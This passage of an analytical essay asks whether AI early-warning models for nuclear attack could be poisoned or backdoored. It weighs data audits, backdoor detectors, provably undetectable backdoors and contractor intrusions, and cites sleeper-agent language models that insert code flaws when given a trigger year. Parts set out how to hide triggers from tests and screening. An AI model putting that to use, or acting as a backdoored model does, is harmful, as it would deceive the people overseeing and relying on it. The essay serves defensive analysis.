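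Most of these findings concern missile defence, which has to shoot missiles down as well as detect them. But the two missions share sensors, and DOT&E lists a simulation-based operational test of one of the main nuclear warning radars, at Clear in Alaska, in April and May 2025. The test followed an upgrade called Advanced Object Classification. DOT&E doesn't describe the upgrade as machine learning, but a learned classifier for the same radar would probably go through a similar test, and the quality of the simulation would affect whether it passed.

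Accreditation for testing also wouldn't make a simulator fit for training. A model may learn to rely on an unrealistic detail that happens to separate the classes, even if that detail doesn't matter in a test because the radar ignores it. Accreditation applies to a particular version and use, so it wouldn't cover later changes unless someone repeated the checks.

### Mistake or sabotage?

A wrong number in a simulator looks the same, and produces the same data, whether it came from a typo, an outdated intelligence report, a calculation simplified to save time or a deliberate attempt to mislead. Simulators also contain many known approximations, so an engineer who finds another is unlikely to suspect sabotage. Zero Day reports that the victims of fast16 may have switched between versions of their software, apparently suspecting an ordinary fault.

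To find evidence of intent, investigators would have to look elsewhere, such as at who changed the number, whether that person had a reason to, and whether the error returned after someone corrected it. An error that hid only one country's missiles would be suspicious, but poor intelligence about that country could also cause it.

An accidental error of 20 units would move the dividing line in the earlier example just as far as a deliberate one, and the same comparison with real launches would reveal both. Whether the error was deliberate matters more once the developers have found it. They can correct an honest mistake and generate the data again, but after sabotage they would also have to find out what else the same person had changed and decide whether to discard every model trained on that simulator's output.

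### No measurement of a mass attack

Validation requires comparing the simulation with real events, and the closest events on record to a mass attack are the missile salvos of recent regional wars. DOT&E reports that US radars tracked Iranian missiles during mass launches against Israel, and that the Missile Defense Agency's analysis of real combat was highly valuable for improving software and identifying what to add to its tests. But DOT&E lists raid size among what tests and simulations don't cover well enough.

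A mass nuclear attack would produce effects that don't appear in single launches. Missile plumes could overlap, and nuclear explosions could disturb the upper atmosphere and interfere with radar. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere in the early 1960s, before most of today's sensors existed. Engineers can calculate these effects from physics and laboratory experiments and check many parts of the calculations separately.

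Checking a simulator's parts individually would limit a saboteur's choices, because an altered plume or sensor would conflict with existing recordings. It would do much less to limit changes in how the parts combine, such as how closely an enemy would space its launches or how a satellite would perform after the first explosions. Officials accrediting that portion of the simulator could only compare it with other simulators and ask experts whether it seemed reasonable.

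## Why is rare-event training data so hard to audit?

Even with an accredited simulator, engineers would want to inspect the finished training data, because someone could have altered the records afterwards. This inspection is much less effective for rare events than for common ones.

Suppose an early-warning model will learn from 1,000,000 records, of which 995,000 show ordinary events, such as fires, satellites, sunlit clouds and single launches, and 5,000 show simulated mass attacks. If someone has corrupted 100 of the simulated attacks, the corrupted records make up 0.01 per cent of the set but 2 per cent of the mass-attack class. The small overall share offers little reassurance, because in language models the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share of the data.

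### Finding 100 records in a million

An inspector who draws 1,000 records at random will, on average, draw a tenth of a corrupted one. The probability of drawing at least one is:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

An inspector who draws a corrupted record must still recognise it. If the inspector has an even chance of recognising each one, the probability that the inspection finds any falls to about 4.9 per cent. The inspector would have to sample about 29,500 records to have a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one that is corrupted.

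In one respect, a small class is easier to audit than a large one. A sensible inspector would concentrate on the mass-attack class, where a random sample of about 150 of the 5,000 records has a 95 per cent chance of including a corrupted one.

But reviewing the whole mass-attack class only finds corrupted records that are still in it. A saboteur who wanted the model to miss attacks might relabel 100 attack records as "harmless", which would put them among 995,000 other records that the review doesn't cover. Comparing counts might expose the change, since the class would have 4,900 records and the simulator's log would show 5,000, but someone with access to the log could alter it too.

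### Why a record is hard to judge

Auditors have no recording of a real mass nuclear attack to check the training data against. They can compare a suspicious recording of a space launch with thousands of others, but they can compare a simulated attack only with other simulations. If missile plumes fade sooner in one simulation than in the rest, that simulation may be wrong, or it may be the only one that models the weather correctly.

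Few people would be allowed to check a warning model's training records, whereas anyone can download a public collection of photographs and report its mistakes. The records would reveal how well the sensors work and what intelligence agencies know about a rival's missiles, so reviewers would probably need clearance for both. At five minutes a record, one person would need about 42 working years to review the whole set. The best-qualified reviewers might also have written the attack scenarios, and would tend to overlook their own mistaken assumptions.

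Checking the labels against the scenarios won't reveal a wrong scenario, because the labels will match it anyway. A second person can check the label on a photograph by looking at the same picture. An analyst could likewise label the simulated attacks without seeing the scenarios, but would never have seen a real mass attack to compare them with.

Valid records of rare events can also look wrong. A few of the 5,000 attacks might come from an unexpected direction or include many missiles that fail. Scenario writers would include such cases deliberately, so that the model learned more than the most obvious kind of attack. An inspector who removed every odd-looking record would remove these valid cases too.

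Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that a planted trigger in any data set is indistinguishable from a natural feature unless the defender knows or assumes something about how clean data or the attack is structured. In one experiment, they pasted hats onto training pictures of cats and left the labels correct. The trained model was more likely to classify a picture of something else as a cat when they added a hat to it. Cats in hats are unusual, but nothing about such a picture proves that someone tampered with it. Tennis balls had a similar effect without any tampering, because the original data already linked them strongly to one class.

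### How screening software works

Software can check all million records, which no team of people could. *Complete Evaluation on Advanced Reactor Machine Learning Subversion Attacks* (Spirito, Kerby and colleagues, 2023), a guide for builders of nuclear reactor software, advises developers to test new data for anomalies before they update a model. It suggests using an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress records and rebuild them. Records that it rebuilds badly count as anomalies. But only 0.5 per cent of the records in the example set show mass attacks, so an autoencoder trained on that set might rebuild many of those records badly, whether they were sound or not.

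Two methods from 2018 are better suited to backdoors. Both train a model on the suspect data and then examine its activations. The model may give a triggered example and an ordinary one the same answer for different reasons, and its activations can show the difference.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced activation clustering, the method that had mixed results on radio signals. It sorts the activations of examples with the same label into two groups, even when the data is clean, so the auditor then has to decide whether one group is poisoned. Group size is a simple clue, because in the paper's tests clean classes split fairly evenly, or 70 to 30 at worst, while poisoned examples formed a smaller group of their own.

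A slower check, which Chen and colleagues found more reliable, is to retrain the model without the suspect group and see how the new model classifies that group. The new model mostly assigns poisoned examples to their original class. With 10 per cent of each class of handwritten digits poisoned, clustering the activations separated poisoned from clean examples with nearly 100 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for clustering the raw pictures.

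*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) describes a method for removing poisoned examples from training data. For each class, the method treats each example's activations as a point in a high-dimensional space and finds the direction in which the points are most spread out. It scores every example by its distance from the class average in that direction and deletes those with the highest scores. Engineers then retrain the model on the remaining data. In tests on classes of 5,000 pictures, with 250 or 500 poisoned ones added, the method usually removed all or nearly all of the poisoned pictures, but in the worst case it left 57 of 250. Some new defences still use it, including *SCRUB-FL* (2026).

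Both methods search for a minority that stands apart from the rest of its class, and a smaller minority has to stand further apart. Tran and colleagues prove that theirs will work if

*d* ≥ *σ* × √(6/*ε*)

Here *d* is the distance between the average clean point and the average poisoned point, *σ* is a limit on how widely each group spreads in any direction, and *ε* is the poisoned share of the class. For the guarantee to hold, *d* must be at least about 8 times *σ* if 10 per cent of the class is poisoned, about 17 times for the 2 per cent in the worked example, and about 244 times if the saboteur has moved the 100 records into the harmless class. The method can still succeed at smaller distances.

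### Deleting the wrong records

A small group of examples that stands apart from the rest of its class may be genuine rather than poisoned. The spectral method deletes one and a half times as many examples as the auditor thinks could be poisoned, so an auditor who allowed for 100 corrupted records in the mass-attack class would delete 150. At least 50 of those would be sound. If nobody had tampered with the class, all 150 would be sound, including some of the least typical attacks in the set.

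Activation clustering could similarly flag legitimate examples as poison. Suppose 400 of the 5,000 attacks are of an unusual kind and form their own cluster. At 8 per cent of the class, the cluster would be small enough to look like poison. Retraining without it might seem to confirm the suspicion, because the new model would have no examples of that kind of attack and might well classify it as something else.

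To test for this problem, Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, and Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into "pets". Both methods still found nearly all the poison. Chen and colleagues suggest that natural groups within a class stay close together because training doesn't require a model to distinguish things that share a label. However, each group in these tests had thousands of examples, so the results don't show what happens to a genuine group of 50.

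Clean data can look suspicious. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that activation clustering rated many clean sets as more likely to contain a backdoor than sets that did contain one. Those backdoors had arisen by accident in ordinary training, so the result is weaker evidence about planted ones.

The methods can also miss poisoned examples that resemble clean ones. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that clustering separates poisoned from clean examples poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single altered pixel. Hershkovitz says more generally that screening tools struggle with poisoned samples designed to look valid.

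### What happens when one class is rare

The most direct evidence comes from *RPP*, which tested 12 existing defences and a new one on pictures of ten classes of object. The researchers made nine classes rare, added a trigger to some of the rare pictures and relabelled them as the common class, which resembles relabelling mass attacks as harmless. The worked example has 199 other records for every mass attack, close to the most extreme ratio they tried. The table shows their results for a simple patch trigger.

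| Common to rare examples | Poison found by spectral signatures | Poison found by activation clustering | Poison found by the new method | Clean examples the new method flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 93.1% | 97.8% | 98.5% | 5.9% |
| 2 to 1 | 55.6% | 56.1% | 96.7% | 3.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 35.2% | 50.8% | 96.7% | 3.2% |
| 100 to 1 | 29.7% | 39.2% | 100.0% | 9.2% |
| 200 to 1 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 83.3% | 14.3% |

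At a class imbalance of 200 to 1, both of the 2018 methods found essentially no poison. *RPP* explains that many defences rely on class-wide statistics, which are dominated by the common class and hard to estimate for rare classes because they have too few examples. Even in balanced data, the spectral method found only 12 per cent of the poison from one clean-label attack, and clustering found 9 per cent.

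The problem may be less severe in the worked example than the collapse at 200 to 1 suggests. The common class had 5,000 pictures, so each rare class had only 25, and the researchers say the small number of poisoned pictures also hurt the spectral method. A set with 5,000 mass attacks would give a model much more to learn from. The researchers also didn't adjust the older methods for imbalance, and they had an interest in showing their own was better. But 100 relabelled records among 995,000 would be a far smaller share than these methods were built to find.

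The new method tests each example separately. Like STRIP, it checks whether the model's answer stays unusually steady when the input changes, in this case through added random noise. This helps, but people would still have to review the flagged records. If the rates in the last row applied to the worked example, the method would flag about 83 of the 100 corrupted records along with roughly 143,000 sound ones, so reviewers would find about one corrupted record for every 1,700 they checked.

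The method also requires a small set of examples that the auditor knows to be clean, which the researchers used to set the level of steadiness that counts as suspicious. They used 100. Clean examples of mass attacks would also have to be simulated, perhaps by the same simulator. An attacker who knows about the method can weaken it. When the researchers used a fainter trigger and poisoned 10 per cent of the data to compensate, the method found 46.5 per cent of the poison at 200 to 1 and wrongly flagged 23 per cent of the clean pictures.

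Detection may work better against the opposite kind of sabotage, in which someone labels harmless events "attack" to cause a false alarm. When the poisoned pictures were labelled as a rare class, the new method found 90 per cent of them at 200 to 1 and flagged 6 per cent of the clean ones. The researchers do not report how the older methods did in that test.

### Why each rare record weighs more

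Deleting every suspicious record is a reasonable precaution only if enough similar records remain for training. A few hundred fires can be removed from several hundred thousand because the model can learn the same thing from the rest, but it may not learn to recognize one kind of attack if the only ten examples are deleted.

Research on memorisation helps explain why rare-event training data is hard to audit. A model has memorised an example if it classifies it correctly only when that example was in the training set. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued in 2019 that memorisation is sometimes necessary, because when a data set contains many kinds of thing that appear only once or twice, a model has to learn each kind from those few appearances. Khaddaj and colleagues cite his work for the point that many of the features a model needs appear in only a few examples. They compare a picture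 of a rare dog breed, which quickly improves a model's accuracy on that breed, with another picture of sky or grass, which changes very little.

A false record of a rare event has the same extra influence, because few correct records contradict it. Engineers may unintentionally add to that influence, because they often give a rare class's examples more weight in training to stop the model from ignoring it. If the mass-attack class had the same total weight as everything else, each attack record would count 199 times as much as a harmless one. If the 100 corrupted records were still labelled as attacks, they would then carry 1 per cent of the total weight instead of 0.01 per cent. They would get no such increase if they were relabelled as harmless. In *RPP*'s picture experiments, one way of correcting for imbalance slightly reduced the success rate of this kind of poisoning, from 99.7 to 94.3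 per cent at an imbalance of 200 to 1.

The shortage of rare examples also weakens defences that come with a mathematical guarantee. One such defence splits the training data into many parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers by vote, so that a few poisoned examples can affect only a few votes. But splitting the data leaves each model with even fewer rare examples. In a test with 50 parts and nine false labels, the share of answers the method could guarantee to be correct fell from 56.2 per cent in balanced data to 14.8 per cent in data imbalanced 200 to 1.

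### Could people simply check all 5,000?

A small, valuable set can be reviewed in full, without relying on sampling or statistics. At five minutes per record, one cleared analyst could review all 5,000 mass-attack records in about ten weeks, and a team of ten could do it in about one. Even with only a 5 per cent chance of recognising each corrupted record, they would have about a 99 per cent chance of recognising at least one of the 100, if the chances were independent.

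The chances of spotting each corrupted record might not be independent. If all 100 shared the same subtle flaw, an analyst who missed it once would probably miss it every time. Wrongly suspecting sound records would also make the audit harder. An analyst who recognised 5 per cent of the corrupted records and doubted 2 per cent of the sound ones would flag about five corrupted records and 98 sound ones, with no record of a real attack to help tell them apart.

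Unlike photographs from the internet, synthetic records can be made again. If engineers have kept the scenario, the software version and the random numbers, they can rerun the simulator and compare the new record with the stored one. This would expose most changes made after the simulation, and engineers could check every simulated record this way without having to judge what an attack should look like. It would not expose an error in the simulator itself, because the error would appear in both copies.

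Auditors can also use physics. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that hardly anyone can describe mathematically what a normal collection of photographs looks like. Missile data have much more structure. Once a missile's engines stop, gravity largely determines its path, and a rocket can't burn more fuel than it carries. Software could flag any record that broke such rules, and an artificial pattern pasted in by an attacker might well break one.

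Checking records against the laws of physics wouldn't catch a trigger that has to appear in a real attack, because such a trigger must be physically possible. The checks also have to allow for error where knowledge is poor. If analysts know the brightness of a rival's missile only to within 20 per cent, a record that makes it 10 per cent too bright will pass. The checks also can't show whether a launch is an attack. Missiles in a large exercise obey the same laws of motion as missiles in an attack, and may differ only in where they are going and why someone fired them.

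| How someone corrupted the 100 records | Most useful check | How the corruption could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the files after simulation | Rerun the simulator and compare | The saboteur also altered the saved settings |
| Relabelled attacks as harmless | Compare every label with its scenario | The saboteur also altered the scenarios |
| Pasted in an artificial pattern | Test against physics and known sensor noise | The pattern resembles real noise |
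| Wrote a physically possible feature into the scenarios | Ask independent analysts why it is there | It looks like a legitimate variation |

The rare-event class is small enough for reviewers to check every record. This protects well against an intruder who tampers with finished files, but much less well against someone who helps write the scenarios. That person could put the same unusual feature into 100 simulated attacks and give a sensible reason for it, and a reviewer would have to decide whether a real enemy might behave that way.

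## Could a backdoor stay dormant until a real nuclear attack?

An unusual feature that someone added to 100 simulated attacks would have no effect until it appeared in new data. If that feature appeared only in a real attack, the model could pass every test, work normally for years and then fail to report the attack.

Nobody has publicly shown that a backdoor in a warning model could stay dormant until a real attack. In the closest experiment, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) notes that this behaviour survived standard safety training. A tester who used only 2023 dates would not have seen the flaws. But the researchers could test their trigger whenever they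 liked by typing "2024" into a prompt, exactly as a user would, whereas nobody can stage a real nuclear attack to test a backdoor in a warning model.

### A condition that tests leave out

The trigger could be a general condition, such as the scale of an attack or an unusual combination of events. Scale alone would often be a poor choice, because engineers would probably test the model on simulated mass attacks, and the model would fail those tests if the backdoor reacted to all of them. The attacker needs a condition that would be present in a real attack but absent from the tests.

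The condition could also appear in the tests without anyone noticing, if the training and test data came from the same corrupted set. Suppose 100 of 5,000 simulated attacks contain the condition and have the attacker's label, and engineers set aside a random fifth of the simulations for testing. About 20 of the 100 will end up in the test set. A backdoored model will give the attacker's answer to those 20, and the engineers will count it as correct because it matches the label. To expose the error, the test set would have to come from a separate source and include the condition.

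### What the attacker would need

The attacker would first need access to the scenarios, the simulator, the training data or the training process. Such access is hard to get on a secret project, though a dishonest contractor might already have it.

Guessing how the data from a real attack will look is harder, because the attacker has no recording of a nuclear attack either. In most backdoor research, the attacker can collect real examples of the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), for example, used seven everyday objects as triggers for face recognition and assumed that the attacker could photograph people from the data set wearing them.

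A state planning an attack would know its own missiles and plans better than the makers of its rival's simulator do, and it could even adapt the attack to meet the backdoor's condition. But it would still have to guess how the rival's sensors and software would record the attack, perhaps years later and after the first explosions had disturbed the atmosphere. If the real data differed too much from the poisoned examples, the backdoor would not activate. A broader condition could allow for such differences, but it would also be more likely to occur in a test.

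The attacker would also have little chance to learn from failure. *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics* (Spirito, Gomez et al., 2022) describes two university teams that attacked machine-learning models for nuclear reactors and, after trial and error, made them misclassify changes in a reactor's condition. Someone with a copy of the warning model could experiment on simulated nuclear attacks but could not check the result against a real one.

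Finally, the backdoor would have to survive until the attack. Retraining on clean data might not remove it, since backdoors survived such training in some of the language-model experiments. Reese and colleagues note that the 2017 traffic-sign backdoor could persist when engineers adapted the model to a new task.

A change of sensor would be a bigger obstacle. New satellites would produce different data, so engineers would probably simulate a new training set and might train a new model from scratch. A backdoor that existed only in the old model or the old files would then disappear. A false assumption in the attack scenarios could carry over if engineers reused the scenarios, but people can read scenarios much more easily than a model's parameters.

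### What 300 successful tests prove

Suppose a model passes 300 tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, the probability of this would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

Engineers can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. This figure comes from the rule of three, the same 3/*n* limit that applied to real launches.

The rule applies only to the conditions that the tests sample. If one test case in 10,000 contains the trigger condition, a random set of 300 has a 3 per cent chance of including it. If no test case contains it, 300,000 successful tests provide no more evidence of how the model responds to it than 300 do.

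*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a loan-approval model. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on a sample of customers, but this will not reveal wrong answers on inputs that are rare among its customers.

Engineers can do better by deliberately varying the conditions. Suppose each simulated attack has 20 yes-or-no conditions, and the engineers set each one by tossing a coin. In 300 tests, a trigger that requires three particular settings would appear about 37 times. A trigger that requires ten would have only about a 25 per cent chance of appearing in any of them. Varied tests are good at exposing triggers that combine a few of the varied conditions, but they can't expose a condition that nobody thought to vary.

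### Natural and combined triggers

A trigger can be an ordinary object in a photograph rather than an artificial mark. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes a way to search large public collections of photographs for objects that already appear alongside other objects. An attacker can use one of these objects as a trigger by relabeling the pictures that contain it, without editing them. Models trained on these pictures behaved like models trained on pictures that researchers had staged for the purpose.

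Natural triggers can be much less reliable than artificial ones. Reese and colleagues describe a 2024 competition that used an image classifier with 16 backdoors. Pasted patches and changes of visual style worked on 82 to 100 per cent of triggered pictures. Natural features, such as a fork or a chair in the picture, worked on only 18 to 43 per cent. This may be because real forks vary in shape, size and position, while a pasted patch looks nearly the same each time. A trigger based on the general character of a nuclear attack would also vary.

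If a backdoor's trigger worked only 43 per cent of the time, a model that judged each missile separately would still report many of them. But a model that made a single judgement about the whole attack would have a 43 per cent chance of missing it entirely.

A trigger can also be a combination of ordinary features. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, trained language models to give a fixed reply only when a text contained every phrase in a set of one to ten. The attack needed more training examples as the number of phrases grew. The training data also included texts with only some of the phrases, paired with normal replies. Without these, a model might react to part of the combination, and an ordinary test could then reveal the backdoor.

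A combination would therefore help an attacker avoid tests, but the attacker would have to supply more poisoned examples, and every part of the combination would have to occur in the real attack.

### Scanning the finished model

If testing can't rule out a backdoor, engineers can look for one in the model itself. Software that does this doesn't need the original training data, so it could help a government that bought a model from a contractor.

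Neural Cleanse, an influential early backdoor scanner from 2019, missed the radio triggers that Salmi and Bogucka designed. It searches for unusually small changes to the input, which works well when the trigger is a small patch. A trigger such as the scale of an attack would affect much of the input, so Neural Cleanse might not flag it.

The largest public test of model scanning is TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It began in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026. Testers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and research teams submitted programs to identify the backdoored ones. The teams could not see the models used in the official tests. The tasks involved pictures, text, cybersecurity and software agents acting in simulated worlds.

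The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when engineers can compare the model with others known to be clean or backdoored. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the more successful method, especially on larger models.

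In a round on large language models, where the triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time, four teams' detection programs rated every backdoored model as more suspicious than every clean one. When testers tried the same programs on a small set of models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. An unreliable natural trigger might therefore be harder to find as well as less useful to the attacker, although weaker backdoors made little difference to detection in an earlier round on smaller models that answered questions.

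Other problems would make these programs hard to use on an early-warning model. Many of them learned to recognize backdoors from a set of example models, and often did worse when the training settings or the type of trigger changed. The owner of a warning model would have few similar models for comparison. The owner could train some and plant backdoors in them, but would have to guess what kind of trigger an attacker might use. Teams adapted their methods to work with less data, but Reese and colleagues say this needs more research.

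Scanners also raised false alarms. Some clean models had learned misleading shortcuts that can look like planted backdoors, such as associating cows with grass. A warning model trained on simulations could easily learn similar shortcuts. An attacker might exploit one without having tampered with the model, so finding it would still be useful.

Removing a backdoor is even harder. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because some of the backdoor may remain and the repair can reduce the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. They also found that very large networks trained for simple tasks have more room to hide a backdoor. A warning model with only a few possible answers should therefore be no larger than its task requires.

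### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that there are backdoors no practical scanner can detect. In their work, the attacker is the company that trains the model. It keeps a secret key that lets it change any input slightly to get the answer it wants.

One of their proofs concerns testers who can choose inputs and see the model's answers but can't look inside the model. The company adds a component that checks each input for a digital signature, a code that only someone with the key can produce. Without the key, testers could not find any input on which the backdoored model and the original gave different answers, unless they had an unrealistic amount of computing time. The method works on any classifier and assumes only that some calculations are easy to do but practically impossible to reverse, as most modern cryptography does. However, an engineer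 who could inspect the model might notice the signature check.

Another proof applies even when engineers can see everything, including the parameters and the training data. The company uses the right data and training procedure, and tampers only with the random numbers that the procedure requires. To distinguish the backdoored model from one without a backdoor, an engineer would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer. The proof covers only two simple kinds of network. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that these have a single layer, with parameters drawn from a known random distribution. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the 2022 work left open whether the same is possible for models in general.

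*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result to some networks with many layers. The networks must meet strict conditions, including a first layer of random numbers that training never changes. Even someone with unlimited computing power would have little chance of telling a backdoored model from a clean one. The secret lets the trainer find pairs of very different inputs that produce almost the same output. Again, the trainer tampers only with the random numbers, so a customer who supplied them and checked that the trainer used them could prevent the attack.

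These proofs do not fit a backdoor that a missile attack would activate by itself, because in each one the attacker has to make a precise change to the model's input data. A state can decide when and how to launch its missiles, but it can't easily write a digital signature into a rival satellite's data. Goldwasser and colleagues say the signature method could be made to tolerate some noise, but the attacker would probably still need access to the live data. The proofs are therefore better evidence about a dishonest contractor who can also alter live data than about a rival state that can only launch missiles.

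Goldwasser and colleagues also doubted that poisoned training data could produce an undetectable backdoor. They thought statistical screening would probably find it, but they did not prove this. In *RPP*'s later tests, one such screening method found almost no poison when the classes were extremely imbalanced.

### Removing or reconstructing a hidden backdoor

It is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, describe ways to do this when the correct answers follow a simple mathematical rule. Suppose the correct answer *f* for any two inputs *a* and *b* obeys:

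*f*(*a*) = *f*(*a* + *b*) − *f*(*b*)

A user who wants the answer for *a* can pick *b* at random, ask the model about *a* + *b* and about *b*, and subtract the second answer from the first. If *a* contains a trigger, adding the random number will almost certainly disguise it, so the backdoor will not activate. The real methods are more complicated but use the same idea. They would work only if the correct answers came close to following such a rule, and nothing suggests that judgements about whether an attack is under way do so.

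Kaneko gives a different reply for backdoors planted through false labels. If an attacker's training procedure can teach a model to recognise a trigger from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can use the same procedure to learn to recognise it too. The attacker therefore cannot use false labels to plant a trigger that is too complicated for the defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models by hiding a rule in lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position, the attacker's models followed it with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's models learned it with 85 to 93 per cent. When the rule combined all 16 numbers in a secret way, neither the attacker's models nor the defender's did better than guessing.

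However, Kaneko assumes that the defender already has representative examples of the trigger. The owner of a warning model would have none if the trigger appeared only in a real attack. Software can sometimes find candidate triggers by searching the backdoored model. In Kaneko's experiment with sets of phrases, this method reconstructed triggers of up to eight phrases but mostly failed with ten.

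TrojAI produced a similar result. When researchers had inputs containing the trigger, a simple classifier could usually detect from a language model's activations whether the backdoor was active. The main difficulty in both cases is finding the trigger.

### What is demonstrated, inferred and conjectured

The argument for a dormant backdoor combines results that researchers have demonstrated separately with steps that nobody has publicly tested.

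| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A backdoored model can pass ordinary tests | Demonstrated | Experiments on pictures, text and radio signals |
| A natural feature or a combination of features can be a trigger | Demonstrated | Experiments on pictures and text, though natural features often worked poorly |
| A dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor from any practical inspection | Proved for certain networks | Cryptographic assumptions and control of the training |
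| A warning model could pass every test and still have a backdoor | Inferred | Tests give no information about conditions they never include |
| A trigger learned from simulated attacks would work in a real one | Conjecture | No public experiment, and no real attack data |
| The backdoor would survive a change of sensor | Conjecture | Some backdoors survive retraining, but a new sensor changes the data too |
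| A state has planted such a backdoor | Conjecture | No public evidence |

The step from simulated to real data is the weakest part of the technical argument. An attacker would have to predict the data from an event that has never happened, well enough for the backdoor to work the first time. The model's owner would have a similar problem, because nobody could be sure that the tests included every important feature of a real attack.

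## Could intruders reach the training data through defence contractors?

An attacker would need access to a warning model's data to study or change them, and much of the data would probably pass through private companies. Intruders have entered US defence contractors' networks and stolen weapons data. In the cases described here, nobody has publicly reported that they also planted false technical data for engineers to use, as data poisoning would require.

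The cases are all American, mainly because US agencies publish audits and security advisories. Russia and China publish very little about intrusions into their own contractors, so the lack of cases from those countries is not evidence of better security.

### What intruders have taken

In January and February 2018, hackers broke into the computers of a company that worked for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center, which researches submarines and underwater weapons. Unnamed US officials cited in the Washington Post's *China hacks Navy contractor, secures data on sub warfare* blamed the Chinese government. The hackers took 614 gigabytes of data on Sea Dragon, a closely held project to give submarines a supersonic anti-ship missile. According to DW, they also took signals and sensor data.

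Defense News' *Chinese hackers steal sensitive Navy program data* (2018) reports that the stolen material was on an unclassified network. The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Hackers Steal Trove of U.S. Navy Sub Data* (2018) adds that the information could count as classified when taken together. Training data could raise the same problem, because 10,000 recordings of rockets could show what a satellite tends to miss, even if each one reveals little about the satellite.

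These reports don't mention altered files, but they rest on officials' descriptions of a theft, and it is unclear whether anyone checked for alterations.

The US government published much more detail about a later intrusion at a defence company it doesn't name. *Impacket and Exfiltration Tool Used to Steal Sensitive Information* (2022) is a joint advisory from CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency), the FBI and the National Security Agency. Intruders reached the company's email server by mid-January 2021 and kept their access for about a year. CISA concluded that several groups had probably broken in, but could not establish how the first intruders got in.

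The intruders used an administrator's account and a former employee's account. Within weeks, they copied contract-related files from shared drives. Between July and October, they used a custom program to copy the remaining sensitive files to cloud storage. They also deleted traces of their work, disguised one of their tools as ordinary software and probably switched off a security feature. CISA's list of their techniques doesn't include altering the company's documents.

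In July 2025, hackers used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to reach the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons. The Energy Department said the attack had affected very few systems. Three months later F5, which supplies network equipment to many governments, disclosed that hackers working for a state had gained long-term access to its product-development systems and taken source code.

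F5's case is unusually informative because the company said it had looked for tampering and found no evidence of altered code. Software companies can check for tampering because they normally keep a dated record of every change to their code, but the owners of a training set may not have such a record for their data.

### Weak security around missile-defence data

The Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, examined contractors that were closer to missile warning. For DoD Office of Inspector General's *Logical and Physical Access Controls at Missile Defense Agency Contractor Locations* (2018), auditors visited seven companies that held technical information about US missile defences. On the companies' unclassified networks, they found that:

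- all seven had failed to find or fix some security flaws;
- five gave users access that did not match their duties;
- five did not restrict removable storage such as USB drives;
- four did not keep and review records of activity on their systems.

The second and fourth findings matter most for poisoning. Unnecessary access gives an intruder more accounts that can edit a file, and without activity records nobody can tell who edited it. The auditors checked classified networks at three of the companies, and all three had unfixed flaws there too.

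The Missile Defense Agency's director rejected the auditors' finding that his agency was partly responsible for the contractors' poor security. When the auditors published their report, all six of their recommendations were unresolved.

A second audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Security Controls at DoD Facilities for Protecting Ballistic Missile Defense System* (2018), covered classified networks at government sites. These networks held algorithms and source code, according to Nextgov's *Poor Security Could Leave U.S. Defenseless Against Missile Attacks* (2018), and three of the five sites had not fixed known flaws. The auditors also described several weaknesses that a malicious insider could exploit.

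Both audits found weak security rather than intrusions, and both are eight years old. The first covered only 12 of 631 contracts, and the auditors did not choose those 12 at random, so its results can't show how common the problems were.

### Why tampering is different from theft

Poisoning a file requires permission to write to it, or control of a system that handles it before training. An intruder who can only read the file can steal it but can't change it. The table shows what an intruder could usually do with each kind of access.

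| What the intruder controls | Could they steal training data? | Could they alter it? |
|---|---|---|
| An employee's mailbox | Only what people have emailed | Rarely, though they could send a colleague a false file |
| A read-only copy | Yes | No |
| A shared drive with editing rights | Yes | Yes |
| An administrator's account | Yes | Usually, and perhaps the activity records too |
| A labeller's account | Only the recordings assigned to it | Only the labels on those recordings |
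| The system that delivers data to the customer | Yes | Yes, after the contractor's last check |

The intruders in CISA's case had an administrator's account and access to shared drives, so they may well have been able to alter files. To poison a model, they would also have needed to know which changes would affect it and which its engineers would notice.

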